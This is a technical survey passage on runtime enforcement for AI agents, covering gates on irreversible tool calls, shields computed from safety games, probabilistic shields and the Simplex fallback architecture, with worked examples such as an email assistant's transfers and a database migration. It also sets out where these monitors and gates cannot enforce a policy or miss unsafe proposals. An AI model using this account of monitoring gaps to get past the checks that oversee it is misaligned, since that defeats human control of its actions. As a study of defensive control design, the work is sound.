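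Whether a monitor can enforce a policy may depend on whether failures are classified as events it can prevent or only observe. One of their policies requires a system that fails to undo its past actions in reverse order before it does anything else. Suppose the system takes two steps, fails, undoes the second step and then fails again before undoing the first. The second failure breaks the policy. A monitor could enforce this policy if it could prevent failures, but in practice it can only observe them. The same problem arises when an agent has to roll back a half-finished task. A gate can block new work until the rollback is complete, but it cannot prevent a network error partway through.

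*Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (Khoury and Hallé, 2015) replaces the two classes with a lattice that partially orders actions by how much control the monitor has over them. For the email assistant, a rough version might look like this.

| Event | Can the monitor prevent it? | Can the monitor delay it? | Can the monitor issue it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receipt in the user's records | Yes | Usually | Yes |
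| Transfer | Yes | Only if the assistant can go on without the bank's reply | Yes, with access to the account |
| Email | Yes | Only if no later call depends on the answer | Yes |
| Approval or revocation by the user | No | No | No |
| Passing of time | No | No | No |

### What a gate can enforce before an irreversible call

Ray considers the case in which the monitor can prevent calls but cannot delay them. The monitor decides whether to allow each proposed call based on the calls that have already taken effect. It can also query a fixed set of predicates, such as whether a text contains personal data, and the theorem assumes that the answers are always correct. Transparency must hold at every step, which restores the strict requirement that the edit automata of 2005 did not have to meet. This requirement is reasonable for irreversible calls, since a payment still in a buffer has not been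 made.

The gate in the theorem runs on an automaton with finitely many control states, a fixed number of registers for data such as account numbers, and counters attached to keys, such as the running totals for rule B. Let $\mathrm{Good}(P)$ be the set of finite traces that contain no bad prefix of $P$. Ray proves that such a gate can soundly and transparently enforce a nonempty policy $P$ if and only if $P$ is a safety property and an automaton of this kind recognises $\mathrm{Good}(P)$. The theorem excludes the empty policy, which forbids every trace. Ligatti and colleagues had found that this was also the only exception for truncation automata, since a monitor has no compliant output under that policy.

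One direction of the proof constructs a gate that runs the automaton alongside the agent and blocks exactly those calls that would take the automaton into a bad state. Every resulting trace has only good prefixes, so for a safety property, the trace complies. If the agent's proposed calls already comply, the automaton never reaches a bad state and the gate never intervenes.

For the other direction, suppose that a gate enforces $P$ but that $P$ is not a safety property. Then some violating trace $x$ has no bad prefix, so for every $n$ there is a compliant trace $z^{(n)}$ that agrees with $x$ on the first $n$ calls. Suppose the agent proposes the calls of $x$ one by one. At step $t$, the history and the proposal are the same as in $z^{(t)}$. Because $z^{(t)}$ is compliant, transparency requires the gate to allow the call there, and a deterministic gate makes the same decision given the same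 information. The gate therefore allows every call of $x$, and the completed trace violates $P$.

This argument and the theorem hold only if soundness has its ordinary meaning, that the completed trace complies. Ray's formal definition requires only that the trace contain no bad prefix. Rule E has no bad prefixes, so a gate that allows everything would be sound for it under that definition.

We still have to show that the gate's own machinery recognises $\mathrm{Good}(P)$. The recogniser runs the gate on a finite trace and rejects the trace as soon as the gate does anything other than allow a call. If the trace is good, it has a compliant continuation, so transparency makes the gate allow every call in it. If the trace has a bad prefix, the gate allows every call before the one that completes the shortest bad prefix, and soundness stops it from allowing that one. The recogniser therefore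 accepts exactly the good traces.

Randomising the gate's decisions does not help either. If a randomised gate must be transparent with probability one on each compliant trace, it allows each call of $x$ with probability one, so it also allows all of $x$ with probability one.

### Why substitution does not close the gap

Edit automata can enforce everything that these gates can, because an edit automaton can drop any action that would complete a bad prefix. The gates cannot enforce everything that edit automata can. Ray's counterexample is the looser version of rule E, which requires every payment to have a later confirmation. A gate that allows a payment risks soundness, because the confirmation may never come, and a gate that blocks it breaks transparency, because the confirmation might have come next. An edit automaton avoids this choice by holding the payment. Ray notes that each class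 belongs to its own model, and that irreversibility removes the power the edit automaton relies on.

Letting the gate substitute a different call does not avoid this limit, because the proof above does not depend on what the gate does when it refuses a call. Transparency requires the gate to leave every call of a compliant run unchanged, so it must allow each call of $x$ whatever alternatives it has. In the payment example, replacing the payment with something else alters a compliant run, and replacing it with an equivalent payment leaves the original problem unsolved.

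Substitution can still make refusals less disruptive. When the assistant proposes the forged transfer to account N, the gate could replace it with a message asking the user to check the account number, provided that the message keeps the trace good. In the theory, passing the decision to a person works the same way as long as the person always returns a safe call. Ray does not prove anything about people who sometimes approve an unsafe one.

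Developers can sometimes avoid the problem by changing the tools. Bauer and colleagues use an edit automaton to combine taking apples and paying for them into a single transaction that happens completely or not at all. A bank or an accounting system could offer one tool that both makes a transfer and records its receipt. The gate then has a single call to allow or refuse, and the tool's developer has to guarantee that the money never moves without the receipt being recorded.

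## Computing a shield as a game against the environment

A gate can enforce rule A by looking only one call ahead, because the run still complies after the gate refuses an unapproved transfer. Other rules require looking further ahead. Suppose an agent managing a company's servers opens a change to the live system and must close it successfully before a deadline. No single delay breaks the rule, but after enough delays the agent can no longer be sure of closing the change in time. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) give the example of a car heading for a cliff, where the car has to slow down long before the edge.

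A shield is a monitor computed in advance from a formal policy and a model of how the environment can respond. It intervenes at the last point where it can still guarantee compliance, which may be several steps before a violation would occur.

### The winning region

The algorithm treats a run as a game between two players. The controller chooses the actions, and the environment chooses everything else, such as whether a tool succeeds. The algorithm treats the environment as an opponent, even if it isn't hostile, so that the shield works for every response the environment model allows. The language model is not a player because the shield can override anything it proposes, so the shield's guarantee holds for any language model, including one that an attacker is steering.

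Alshiekh and colleagues build the game from two automata. The policy automaton follows the trace and enters an error state when the trace breaks the rule. The environment model tracks which responses are possible. Each game state consists of one state from each automaton.

Let $F$ be the set of game states in which no violation has occurred, and let $\mathrm{Post}_a(s)$ be the set of states that the game may reach when the controller takes action $a$ in state $s$. *Safety-Guarantee Controller Synthesis for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2010) defines

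$$\mathrm{CPre}(X) = \{\, s : \exists a\ \ \mathrm{Post}_a(s) \subseteq X \,\},$$

the states in which some action leads into $X$ however the environment responds. The algorithm starts with $W_0 = F$ and repeats

$$W_{i+1} = F \cap \mathrm{CPre}(W_i)$$

until nothing changes. Each round removes the states in which every action gives the environment a way out of the current set. $W_i$ therefore contains the states from which the controller can avoid a violation for at least $i$ more steps. With finitely many states the process must stop, and what remains is the winning region

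$$W = \nu X.\ F \cap \mathrm{CPre}(X),$$

where $\nu$ denotes the largest set $X$ that equals $F \cap \mathrm{CPre}(X)$. *AbsSynthe* (2014) works from the other side, by growing the set of states from which the environment can force a violation. Every state belongs to exactly one of the two sets.

In each state $s$ of the winning region $W$, the shield permits the actions $a$ for which $\mathrm{Post}_a(s) \subseteq W$. At least one such action exists, because otherwise the algorithm would have removed $s$. The shield does not need the earlier history, because a controller that can win a safety game can do so using only the current state, as *Satisfiability-Based Methods for Reactive Synthesis from Safety Specifications* (2016) notes. According to Cano Córdoba's *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), the computation takes time proportional to the number of states times the number of actions, and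 the permitted actions allow every winning strategy. *Concurrent Permissive Strategy Templates* (2026) uses the same kind of computation to extract strategy templates, which describe many strategies more compactly. MENTOR, a shield for LLM agents, also uses strategy templates.

Amounts and account numbers can make the number of states infinite. *GenSys* (2021) handles infinite-state games by representing sets of states as logical formulas, but the loop may then never finish.

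### A production change with three turns to close

After opening a change, the agent has three turns to close it successfully. On each turn it either calls the closing tool or does something else, such as running a test. A close may fail, but only once. A refused call also uses a turn.

The policy automaton counts the turns left, and the environment model records whether a close has failed. Let $(n, f)$ be the state with $n$ turns left and $f$ failed closes so far, where $f$ is 0 or 1. A run violates the rule if no turns are left and the change is still open.

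| State | After a close | After any other call, or a refusal | Calls the shield permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(3,0)$ | Closed or $(2,1)$ | $(2,0)$ | Any |
| $(2,0)$ | Closed or $(1,1)$ | $(1,0)$ | Close only |
| $(2,1)$ | Closed | $(1,1)$ | Any |
| $(1,1)$ | Closed | Violation | Close only |
| $(1,0)$ | Closed or violation | Violation | None: the state is lost |

The first round removes $(1,0)$, because closing might fail there and any other call misses the deadline. It keeps $(1,1)$, where the one possible failure has already happened and closing must succeed. The second round keeps $(2,0)$, because closing leads either to a closed change or to $(1,1)$. Running another test from $(2,0)$ would lead to $(1,0)$, so closing is the only safe call. The second round removes nothing, so the algorithm stops.

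A gate that refuses only immediate violations would fail here. If the agent proposes a test in $(2,0)$, the gate allows it, because the test breaks no rule and leaves one turn. The agent is then in $(1,0)$, where the outcome depends on whether the final close happens to succeed. Because it may succeed, the trace so far is not even a bad prefix.

The shield has to replace the test in $(2,0)$ with a close, because refusing the test would also use a turn and lead to $(1,0)$. If that close fails, the shield must make sure the agent closes again on the last turn. Basin and colleagues' monitor could not enforce a delivery deadline for a similar reason, but the shield can enforce this one because it can issue the missing call itself. The winning strategy also determines which call to issue, whereas the Simplex architecture relies on a separate trusted fallback.

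The shield is not transparent in Ray's sense, because it can change a run that would have complied, such as one in which the agent runs its test in $(2,0)$ and then closes successfully on the last turn. Alshiekh and colleagues prove a weaker property, minimal interference. For every action the shield blocks, some environment consistent with the model and the run so far would give that action a nonzero probability of leading to a violation, whatever the agent did next. Cano Córdoba describes a small game in which an earlier definition of minimal interference would have required a shield to allow this kind of lucky run, and proposes a definition that does not.

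The shield also enforces only the deadline. It will close a change even if the agent has not finished testing it. If that is dangerous, the policy has to include a rule about tests. Adding one may leave no safe action in $(2,0)$. If so, the algorithm removes that state too, and the shield intervenes a turn earlier.

More generally, if a close can fail up to $k$ times, the agent needs at least $k+1$ turns. If it can fail any number of times, every state with an open change is lost, so the shield blocks the agent from opening any change.

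### When refusing a call is enough

For many rules, a shield computed from the game does no more than an ordinary gate. This happens when refusing a call always leaves the run compliant, whatever the environment does next. Every state in $F$ then has a safe option, so the first round removes nothing and $W = F$. The shield therefore permits exactly the calls that do not immediately break the rule.

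Rules A, B and C for the email assistant are like this because only the assistant's own calls can break them. Computing the winning region is worthwhile when the agent can take on an obligation, as it does when it opens a change, or when the situation can get worse while the agent does nothing.

Alshiekh and colleagues' example of the second kind is a hot-water tank that holds up to 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres a second, up to 1 litre a second flows out, and the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. If the controller opens the valve at 94 litres, 6 more litres may arrive before it can close the valve again, so the shield forbids opening it above 93. When the level gets too low, the shield forces the valve open until the tank holds 4 litres. The game had 602 states, and computing the shield took less than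 a second.

### Correcting a circuit without delay

*Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer et al., 2015) developed the method for computer hardware. A chip design may be too complex to prove correct, even when only a few of its properties are critical. Engineers can instead attach a small circuit, called a shield, that enforces those properties, and leave the rest of the design unchanged. A chip must produce an output at every clock tick, so the shield cannot halt it (as Schneider's earlier monitor would) or hold outputs back (as the earlier edit automaton would). It has to correct a wrong output immediately, before later outputs are available.

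In one example, Bloem and colleagues consider a traffic light where a highway crosses a farm road. The two roads must never both have green, both must have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and both must have had red before green passes from one road to the other. A shield that always showed red on both roads would satisfy all three rules, so they also require the shield to deviate from the design as little as possible.

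After a correction, the shield must interpret the design's later outputs. Suppose the farm road has green and the design wrongly gives green to both roads. The design may have been meant to keep the farm road green or to turn both lights red. The shield outputs one of these but keeps tracking both possibilities until a later output rules one out. It counts a second error only if the new output fits neither possibility, a principle that Bloem and colleagues call "innocent until proved guilty".

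When the design makes an error, a $k$-stabilizing shield may deviate from it for at most $k$ consecutive steps, including the step of the error. If the design makes another error during this recovery period, the shield may enter a fail-safe mode, in which it still enforces the critical properties but no longer limits its deviation from the design. The synthesis tool searches for a winning strategy with $k = 1$ and increases $k$ by one each time the search fails.

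For some rules, no finite $k$ works. Suppose the email assistant must make all transfers in a run from the same account, either current or savings, and its first request names a third account. If the shield substitutes the current account and the assistant uses savings from then on, the shield has to correct every later transfer, although the assistant made only one clear mistake. The same problem arises if the shield substitutes savings and the assistant then uses the current account.

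Bloem and colleagues prove that synthesis takes time

$$O\!\left(k^2 \cdot 2^{2|R|} \cdot |V|^4 \cdot |R|^2\right),$$

where $|R|$ is the number of states in the combined automaton for the properties to be enforced, and $|V|$ the number for properties that the design already satisfies. The exponential term comes from tracking every possible interpretation of an error.

In their experiments, the tool produced the traffic-light shield in a fraction of a second. The shield corrected both bugs they had planted in a controller and changed no other output in the run they report. They then tried nine combinations of properties for an arbiter, the component that decides which part of a chip may use a shared connection. Six combinations took between 0.1 and 242 seconds, and three had not finished after an hour. The number of states alone did not determine the running time, since one combination with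 12 states took 0.1 seconds and another with 12 states and more outputs did not finish within the hour.

They also tested ten common rule patterns, replacing "eventually" with a deadline where necessary. Most were easy, but for one pattern, extending the deadline from 12 to 16 steps increased the synthesis time from 5.4 to 377 seconds and the size of the shield from 2,901 to 13,140 logic gates.

The $k$-step guarantee assumes that errors are rare, which is reasonable for a well-tested circuit but less so for an agent under attack. If the agent proposes one forbidden call after another, the shield still enforces the rule, but its limit on interference no longer applies. Pandya and Wakankar (2020), in *Specification and Optimal Reactive Synthesis of Run-time Enforcement Shields*, describe shields by Wu and colleagues that handle such bursts of errors by minimising the deviation at each step.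 Pandya and Wakankar's own shields minimise the expected deviation over a chosen number of future steps, so they can make a larger correction now to avoid several later.

### Shields before and after a learning agent

Alshiekh and colleagues brought shields to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The program tries random actions while it learns, so it needs protection during training as well as afterwards.

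They place the shield in one of two positions. A pre-shield, which they call preemptive, gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-shield lets the agent choose freely and replaces the action if it is unsafe. If $\delta(g,l,a)$ is the next game state after observation $l$ and action $a$ in state $g$, the pre-shield outputs

$$\{\, a : \delta(g,l,a) \in W \,\},$$

and the post-shield outputs $a$ if it belongs to this set and otherwise some fixed member of the set. The agent can also submit a ranked list of actions, from which the post-shield takes the first safe one.

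A gate on an LLM agent is a post-shield, and it can be added to a trained model without retraining. A harness that removes a tool from the list shown to the model acts as a pre-shield, but a rough one, because it can hide a transfer tool, for example, but cannot list every permitted transfer.

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on robots in grid worlds, a simulated car, an Atari submarine game and the water tank. The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training. Shielded agents also learned faster in most tests. In the submarine game, the shield prevented violations of its two rules about surfacing without changing the agent's score. Computing the grid-world and car shields took two seconds or less.

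An agent trained behind a post-shield may still be unsafe without it. If the agent receives the reward for the replacement action, it has no reason to stop proposing the unsafe one. Penalising the unsafe proposal helps but does not guarantee that the agent will stop making it, so the shield has to stay on either way. Adding a shield only after training has a different drawback, because the agent has not adapted to the interventions. In a test reported in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023), agents trained with a pre-shield outperformed agents given a post-shield after training.

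### Shields that accept some risk

The shields described so far rule out every violation that the model allows, however unlikely, which can be too strict. Suppose each attempt to close the production change fails with probability 10%, independently of the others. An agent that keeps trying for three turns misses the deadline only once in a thousand runs, but an ordinary shield would still block it from opening the change, because all three attempts could fail.

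Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, compare risks instead. For each action $a$, they compute $\mathrm{val}(a)$, the probability of a violation if the agent takes $a$ and then makes the safest possible choices. A $\delta$-shield permits $a$ when

$$\delta \cdot \mathrm{val}(a) \le \min_{a'} \mathrm{val}(a').$$

With $\delta = 1$ it permits only the safest actions, and with $\delta = 0$ it permits everything.

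They tested this on Pac-Man with a ten-step lookahead. During training in the smallest maze, with one ghost, the shield raised the share of games won from 4% to 84%. With three ghosts the share rose only from 1% to 7%, and with four the agent won no games with or without the shield, although the shield did improve its average score. Ten steps were too few to keep the agent from being surrounded. In a simulated warehouse, shielding the eight crossings nearest the exit raised the success rate from 16% to 71%.

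A $\delta$-shield does not keep the total risk below any fixed limit, as the production change shows. With three turns left, closing at once carries a 0.1% risk and running a test first carries 1%. With two turns left the risks are 1% and 10%, and with one turn left they are 10% and 100%. The test is always ten times as risky as closing, so a shield with $\delta = 0.1$ permits it every time, and an agent that runs it every turn is certain to miss the deadline. Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a sequence of bad choices can build up risk in this way, because each risk value assumes safe choices afterwards.

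Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, show that no shield can keep every agent within a probability limit on violations without interfering with some agents that already comply. Suppose a coin toss sends the agent to one of two situations, each with a safe action and a bad action that causes a violation, and the rule allows a violation in at most half of all runs. An agent that takes the bad action only after heads or only after tails complies, but one that takes it after both always causes a violation. After heads, the shield has no information about what the agent would have done after tails. If it permits the bad action in both situations, it is unsafe, and if it blocks the action in either one, it interferes with a compliant agent. Heck and colleagues construct shields that do keep agents within the limit, for example by fixing which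 of the two situations may carry the risk.

### Conditions of the guarantee

An ordinary shield guarantees that no run violates the policy, whatever the agent proposes, if three conditions hold. The environment model must include every response that can occur, the shield must observe every relevant event exactly, and the winning region must contain the state in which the run starts.

Alshiekh and colleagues build the first condition into the game. They count a game state as safe if the policy automaton has not reached its error state or if the environment has already done something that the model excludes. Under the model in the production example, a close cannot fail twice, so the shield lets the agent run another test in $(2,1)$. The guarantee does not cover the case where the final close also fails and the change stays open past the deadline.

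The model can be coarse and may allow responses that never happen, as long as it includes every response that does. Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for such a model the main downside of their approach and argue that it is unavoidable when the safety of an action depends on the state of the environment. For an LLM agent, someone has to write down how each tool can fail in ways that matter to the policy. Adding more possible failures makes the model more likely to be correct but shrinks the winning region, as in the case of unlimited failed closes.

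Delayed results also shrink the winning region. Suppose the result of a close arrives one turn late, and closing a change twice is a violation. If the agent runs a test on the first turn and closes on the second, it must act on the third without knowing whether the close worked. Closing again is a violation if the first close succeeded, and doing anything else is a violation if it failed. So the agent must close on the first turn, wait for the result and close again on the third if necessary. With a deadline of two turns, it could not safely open a change. Cano Córdoba gives a game with a similar delay that the controller can win only if it remembers its own last action, so a shield for a slow tool has to record the calls whose results have not arrived.

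## Switching to a trusted fallback in the Simplex architecture

Computing a shield requires a model of the environment and a state space small enough to search. Engineers often already have a simpler procedure they trust, such as applying the brakes. The Simplex architecture lets an untrusted controller run the system as long as the trusted procedure could still take over safely. Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues recount in *Provable Correct and Adaptive Simplex Architecture for Bounded-Liveness Properties* that the architecture's inventors wanted a reliable way to upgrade control software on a running system. Operators could try new software while a proven controller was ready to take over.

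### Three parts and a recoverable region

The Simplex architecture pairs an advanced controller, which performs well but has not been proved safe, with a baseline controller simple enough to verify. At regular intervals, a decision module chooses which one controls the system. The baseline does not have to do the same job as the advanced controller. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, give the examples of emergency braking and hovering in place, neither of which gets a vehicle to its destination.

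The baseline cannot rescue the system from every state. Brakes are no help to a fast car one metre from a wall. The recoverable region $R$ is the set of states from which the baseline keeps the system safe forever. Phan, Grosu and colleagues, in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, define it as the largest set that satisfies

$$s \in R \Rightarrow f(s, \beta(s)) \in R \quad \text{and} \quad R \cap U = \emptyset,$$

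where $U$ is the set of unsafe states, $\beta(s)$ is the baseline's action in state $s$, and $f$ gives the next state. $R$ is never larger than a shield's winning region, because it depends on what one particular controller can do.

Let $T$ be the time between decisions, and let $\mathrm{Reach}_{\le T}(x)$ be every state the system could enter before the next decision if the advanced controller stays in charge. The decision module may leave it in charge only if

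$$\mathrm{Reach}_{\le T}(x) \subseteq R.$$

Checking that the current state $x$ is in $R$ is not enough, because a car that can stop now may be unable to stop half a second later.

The safety proof is an induction over decision periods. Suppose the system is in $R$ when the decision module makes a decision. The system then stays in $R$ up to and including the next decision, by the switching condition if the module leaves the advanced controller in charge, and by the definition of $R$ if it hands control to the baseline. Since $R$ contains no unsafe states, the system is safe throughout that period, and the same argument applies to the next one. A system that starts in $R$ is therefore safe at all times.

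Like a shield's guarantee, the proof assumes nothing about the untrusted controller's choice of actions. It does assume that $R$ is correct, that $\mathrm{Reach}$ leaves nothing out, that the module measures the state correctly and that decisions arrive on time. The untrusted controller must also be unable to tamper with the switch. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) addresses tampering by running the neural network in one virtual machine and the monitor and baseline in another, on the same chip. Its switch also handles late answers, since neural networks on ordinary operating systems have unpredictable response times.

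### When a car has to brake

A car drives towards a wall at 10 m/s. Its decision module acts every 0.5 s, its advanced controller can accelerate at up to 2 m/s², and its baseline brakes at 5 m/s². In the worst case the advanced controller accelerates for the whole period, and the car covers

$$10 \times 0.5 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 2 \times 0.5^2 = 5.25 \text{ m}$$

and reaches 11 m/s. Braking from there takes $11^2 / (2 \times 5) = 12.1$ m. The module must therefore switch to the baseline if the wall is less than 17.35 m away. In general, with speed $v$, acceleration $a$ and braking $b$, the switching distance is

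$$D = vT + \tfrac{1}{2}aT^2 + \frac{(v + aT)^2}{2b}.$$

| | Travelled before the next decision | Speed by then | Braking distance | Switching distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As specified | 5.25 m | 11 m/s | 12.10 m | 17.35 m |
| Decisions every 1 s | 11.00 m | 12 m/s | 14.40 m | 25.40 m |
| Brakes manage only 4 m/s² | 5.25 m | 11 m/s | 15.13 m | 20.38 m |

A module can use any of these figures, provided the figure matches the car's actual decision time and braking. Suppose it still switches at 17.35 m when its decisions take one second. In the worst case the car has 6.35 m left when the brakes come on, needs 14.4 m to stop, and hits the wall at about 9 m/s. If the decisions are on time but a wet road reduces the braking to 4 m/s², the car hits the wall at about 5 m/s. In both cases the proof is still valid, but only for a car with the assumed decision time and braking. Ordinary driving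 may not reveal either mistake, because the advanced controller rarely accelerates towards walls.

The 17.35 m covers anything the advanced controller might do. A module that checks the actual command can be less strict. If the controller proposes to hold the car's speed for the next half second, the car needs only 5 m for that step plus 10 m to brake, so the module can allow that command down to 15 m. Phan and colleagues' decision module takes this approach with a small rover. It simulates one step under the proposed command, then checks that the rover could still brake to a stop 20 cm short of any obstacle, with a further centimetre for what its sensors might miss.

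### Proving that the baseline works

For a car approaching a wall, one line of algebra gives the recoverable region. The region is harder to compute for most systems, and Maderbacher and colleagues complain that many papers on Simplex, old and recent, simply assume a verified baseline and a correct switching rule. The guarantee no longer holds if either assumption is wrong.

Their own method computes every state that the system can reach under the baseline from a set of starting states, and checks that none breaks the rule. If the computation stops finding new states, the result holds for unlimited time. Their example is a pair of connected water tanks. Neither may fill above 0.8 m, and if the right-hand tank drops below 0.12 m, it must be back at 0.3 m within 30 time units. The computation has to round outwards to be safe, and the rounding errors accumulate. The region proven safe can therefore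 be much smaller than the region that is actually safe, and the module then switches unnecessarily.

Maderbacher and colleagues let the proven region grow during operation. When the advanced controller is about to leave the region, the system tries to prove that the baseline could recover from the new state too. If the proof succeeds, the system adds that state, and those reachable from it under the baseline, to the region, so the module does not have to intervene there again.

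### Black-Box Simplex: checking a plan instead of a controller

*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Multi-Agent CPS*, by Sheikhi, Mehmood and colleagues, does not require a verified baseline controller. At each step, the baseline extends the advanced controller's proposed command into a complete plan, such as "do this, then brake to a stop". The decision module checks, by simulation or by computing all reachable states, whether the system would stay safe if it followed the plan and then repeated the last command forever. If the plan passes, the system executes its first command and stores the rest as a backup. If the plan fails or the check takes too long, the system executes the next command from the previous backup.

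The induction now shows that the stored backup plan is safe from the current state at every step. This holds at the start because the designer has to supply one safe plan for the starting state. It continues to hold because the module only replaces a safe plan with another safe plan, and a safe plan minus the command just executed is safe from the state that follows. A bad baseline controller can therefore keep the system from doing useful work, but it can't make the system unsafe. Ordinary Simplex requires more of the designer, who must provide a controller that works from every state the advanced controller may enter. However, the guarantee here depends on a correct runtime check, which needs an accurate model of the system.

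Sheikhi and colleagues also prove that the advanced controller keeps full control if each of its commands leaves some safe plan available, the baseline finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and the module accepts every safe plan. Few real baselines or modules will meet the last two conditions exactly, so some needless interventions are likely.

Black-Box Simplex was tested in simulation. Seven robots started on a circle, each heading for the opposite side, and at the eleventh step the baseline produced a plan in which two paths crossed. The module rejected that plan and used the stored one, which kept the robots apart. In a larger test, F-16 aircraft flew towards the centre of a circle, with neural networks as the baseline for avoiding collisions. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two come within 175 feet of each other. Under Black-Box Simplex with a required separation of 1,500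 feet, the closest approach was 1,602 feet. With fifteen aircraft, the networks alone caused a collision, while Black-Box Simplex kept all the aircraft at least 1,500.5 feet apart. It also interfered less when there was little danger. Four aircraft passed 1,600 feet apart on much straighter paths than under the original networks, which kept them 5,342 feet apart.

Switching every robot to the backup at once can stop all progress. With 13 robots, none reached its target because the group repeatedly fell back and resumed. When Sheikhi and colleagues instead let the module return robots to the backup one at a time until the combined plan passed the check, about 94% reached their targets. With 16 robots, 59% did.

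### Neural Simplex: giving control back

In the original Simplex design, the baseline controller keeps running after a switch until someone re-enables the advanced controller. Phan and colleagues use a module that returns control automatically. Switching back at the edge of the recoverable region would make the system flip between controllers, so the module waits until the system is well inside the region or until a simulation predicts no new switch for some number of steps.

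While the baseline controller is active, the neural controller keeps proposing actions, but they are not executed. Retraining penalizes it heavily for each action that would have taken the system out of the recoverable region. The safety proof assumes nothing about the neural controller, so retraining cannot invalidate the proof.

A rover made 10,000 runs through a field of obstacles, and the decision module switched to the baseline in 456 of them, which gave about 71,000 retraining steps. Phan and colleagues then tested the neural controller alone from 1,000 starting points. Retraining reduced the number of runs in which it proposed an unrecoverable action from 100 to 8, and increased the number in which it reached its target from 865 to 970. This is a good result for training, but the decision module has to stay on because the retrained controller still sometimes proposes unrecoverable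 actions.

The other case is an artificial pancreas, which doses insulin for people with type 1 diabetes. The baseline controller cannot take back a dose already given, so the most cautious thing it can do is turn the pump off. The decision module therefore has to refuse any dose that would make blood sugar fall too low even with the pump off afterwards. A deliberately undertrained controller proposed an unrecoverable dose in all 1,000 test runs, but in none after retraining.

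In a separate test on balancing a pendulum, Phan and colleagues trained some controllers only on the safe replacement actions, without the penalty. These controllers went on to propose unrecoverable actions in all 1,000 runs, while controllers trained with the penalty never did.

### What a tool-using agent can fall back on

For an LLM agent, the advanced controller is the model and the decision module is a gate, but the baseline is much less obvious. *GURU* (2026) provides one for engineering work, where validated software exists for many tasks. Its learned agents propose, a rules engine decides, and a verified solver or collision-avoidance algorithm is the fallback. For agents in general, *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) treats adapting such safety concepts as an open question.

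Sometimes the baseline can do nothing, which is enough for the email assistant's rules on approvals, spending caps and revoked access. For these rules, Simplex, like a shield, reduces to an ordinary gate that allows or blocks each action.

Refusing a call and letting the model try again differs from switching to a fallback, because the untrusted controller remains in charge. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, tested this with two small open models handling airline and retail customers. At best, 21% of the runs with a refused call still completed the task, and in the harder retail tasks almost none did. After three rejections in one turn, their set-up carried out the model's last proposal so that the run could continue, whereas a Simplex module would hand over to the baseline controller. Current models are far more capable and probably recover more often, but a retry by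 the same model is still not a verified fallback.

Stopping an agent can do harm. Suppose an agent is moving a web shop to a new database. It closes the shop to new orders, copies the records, points the shop at the new database and reopens it. The policy lets the shop close for at most 30 minutes. If a monitor halts the agent halfway through the copying, the shop stays closed past the limit, and the monitor has caused the violation.

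A better baseline is a script that discards the copy and reopens the shop on the old database. Suppose the script takes up to 12 minutes, including any extra work created by the agent's next call, and one call takes up to 5 minutes. By the same reasoning as for the car, the agent may start another call only if the shop has been closed for at most $30 - 12 - 5 = 13$ minutes. After that, the module has to run the script, even if the agent reports that it has nearly finished.

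The rollback script is no longer a safe fallback once the shop has taken its first order on the new database, because rolling back would lose that order. From then on, the fallback has to be a procedure that completes the migration. The gate should therefore allow the call that reopens the shop only if this procedure works from every state the call might leave behind, including any state left by a partial failure.

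A human can also be the baseline, but people are slow. If an engineer needs up to 15 minutes to respond and then runs the same 12-minute script, the budget is $30 - 12 - 5 - 15 = -2$ minutes, so the agent is not allowed to close the shop. To permit the closure, either the engineer has to be present from the start or the policy has to allow a longer closure. If the engineer has to work out what to do on arrival, the recovery time has no known upper limit, and the switching condition cannot rely on that engineer as the baseline.

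Black-Box Simplex suggests another arrangement, in which the harness stores a checked recovery plan before every risky call. *Soteria* (2026) comes fairly close: it builds and verifies a plan before the agent calls any tool, then uses that plan to guide recovery if its monitor blocks a call. But if full verification fails, *Soteria* uses the best partly verified plan, which Black-Box Simplex would reject. Also, a plan that was safe from the starting state may not be safe from the agent's state when the monitor blocks a call.

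### Learning the monitor and the fallback

Writing a recovery procedure for every situation is a lot of work, so one might train a model to recover instead. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, do this for LLM agents. Let $\ell(s)$ be the distance of a state $s$ from failure, such as metres to the nearest obstacle or dollars left in a budget. For an agent with information $z$, they define

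$$V(z) = \max_{\pi} \min_{t \ge 0} \ell(s_t),$$

the closest the system ever gets to failure if the agent does its best to avoid it. Where $V$ is negative, failure is unavoidable. A related function scores each possible action. If the score of the agent's proposal is positive, the proposal goes through, and otherwise the fallback takes the action with the highest score. This has the same three parts as Simplex, but reinforcement learning in a simulator only approximates the scores.

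The guardrail, a fine-tuned language model with about a billion parameters, reads text descriptions of a simulated road. When it did all the steering, it reached the goal in 77.3% of runs and failed in 18.8%. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, used without training for the task, reached the goal in 39.5%. A guardrail with access to the exact positions reached it in 85.2%.

The monitor's errors matter more for the guarantee. It flagged only 56% of the proposals from which the guardrail's own fallback could not recover, and it missed the rest because it overestimated the fallback's ability to recover. The induction requires the monitor to flag all of them, since one missed proposal is enough to take the system out of the recoverable region. Pandya and colleagues keep the structure of Simplex, but their monitor does not support the inductive step from one safe decision to the next.

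One comparison supports the Simplex idea that a monitor has to match its fallback. They trained a monitor to detect only actions that would cause a crash at the next step, and paired it with a separately trained recovery policy that drives well on its own. The pair did little better than the unprotected agent because the monitor triggered the switch too late. The same monitor with "stop" as its fallback had the lowest failure rate of all, but only because stopping ended the simulation before the crash, whereas a real car would have kept moving.

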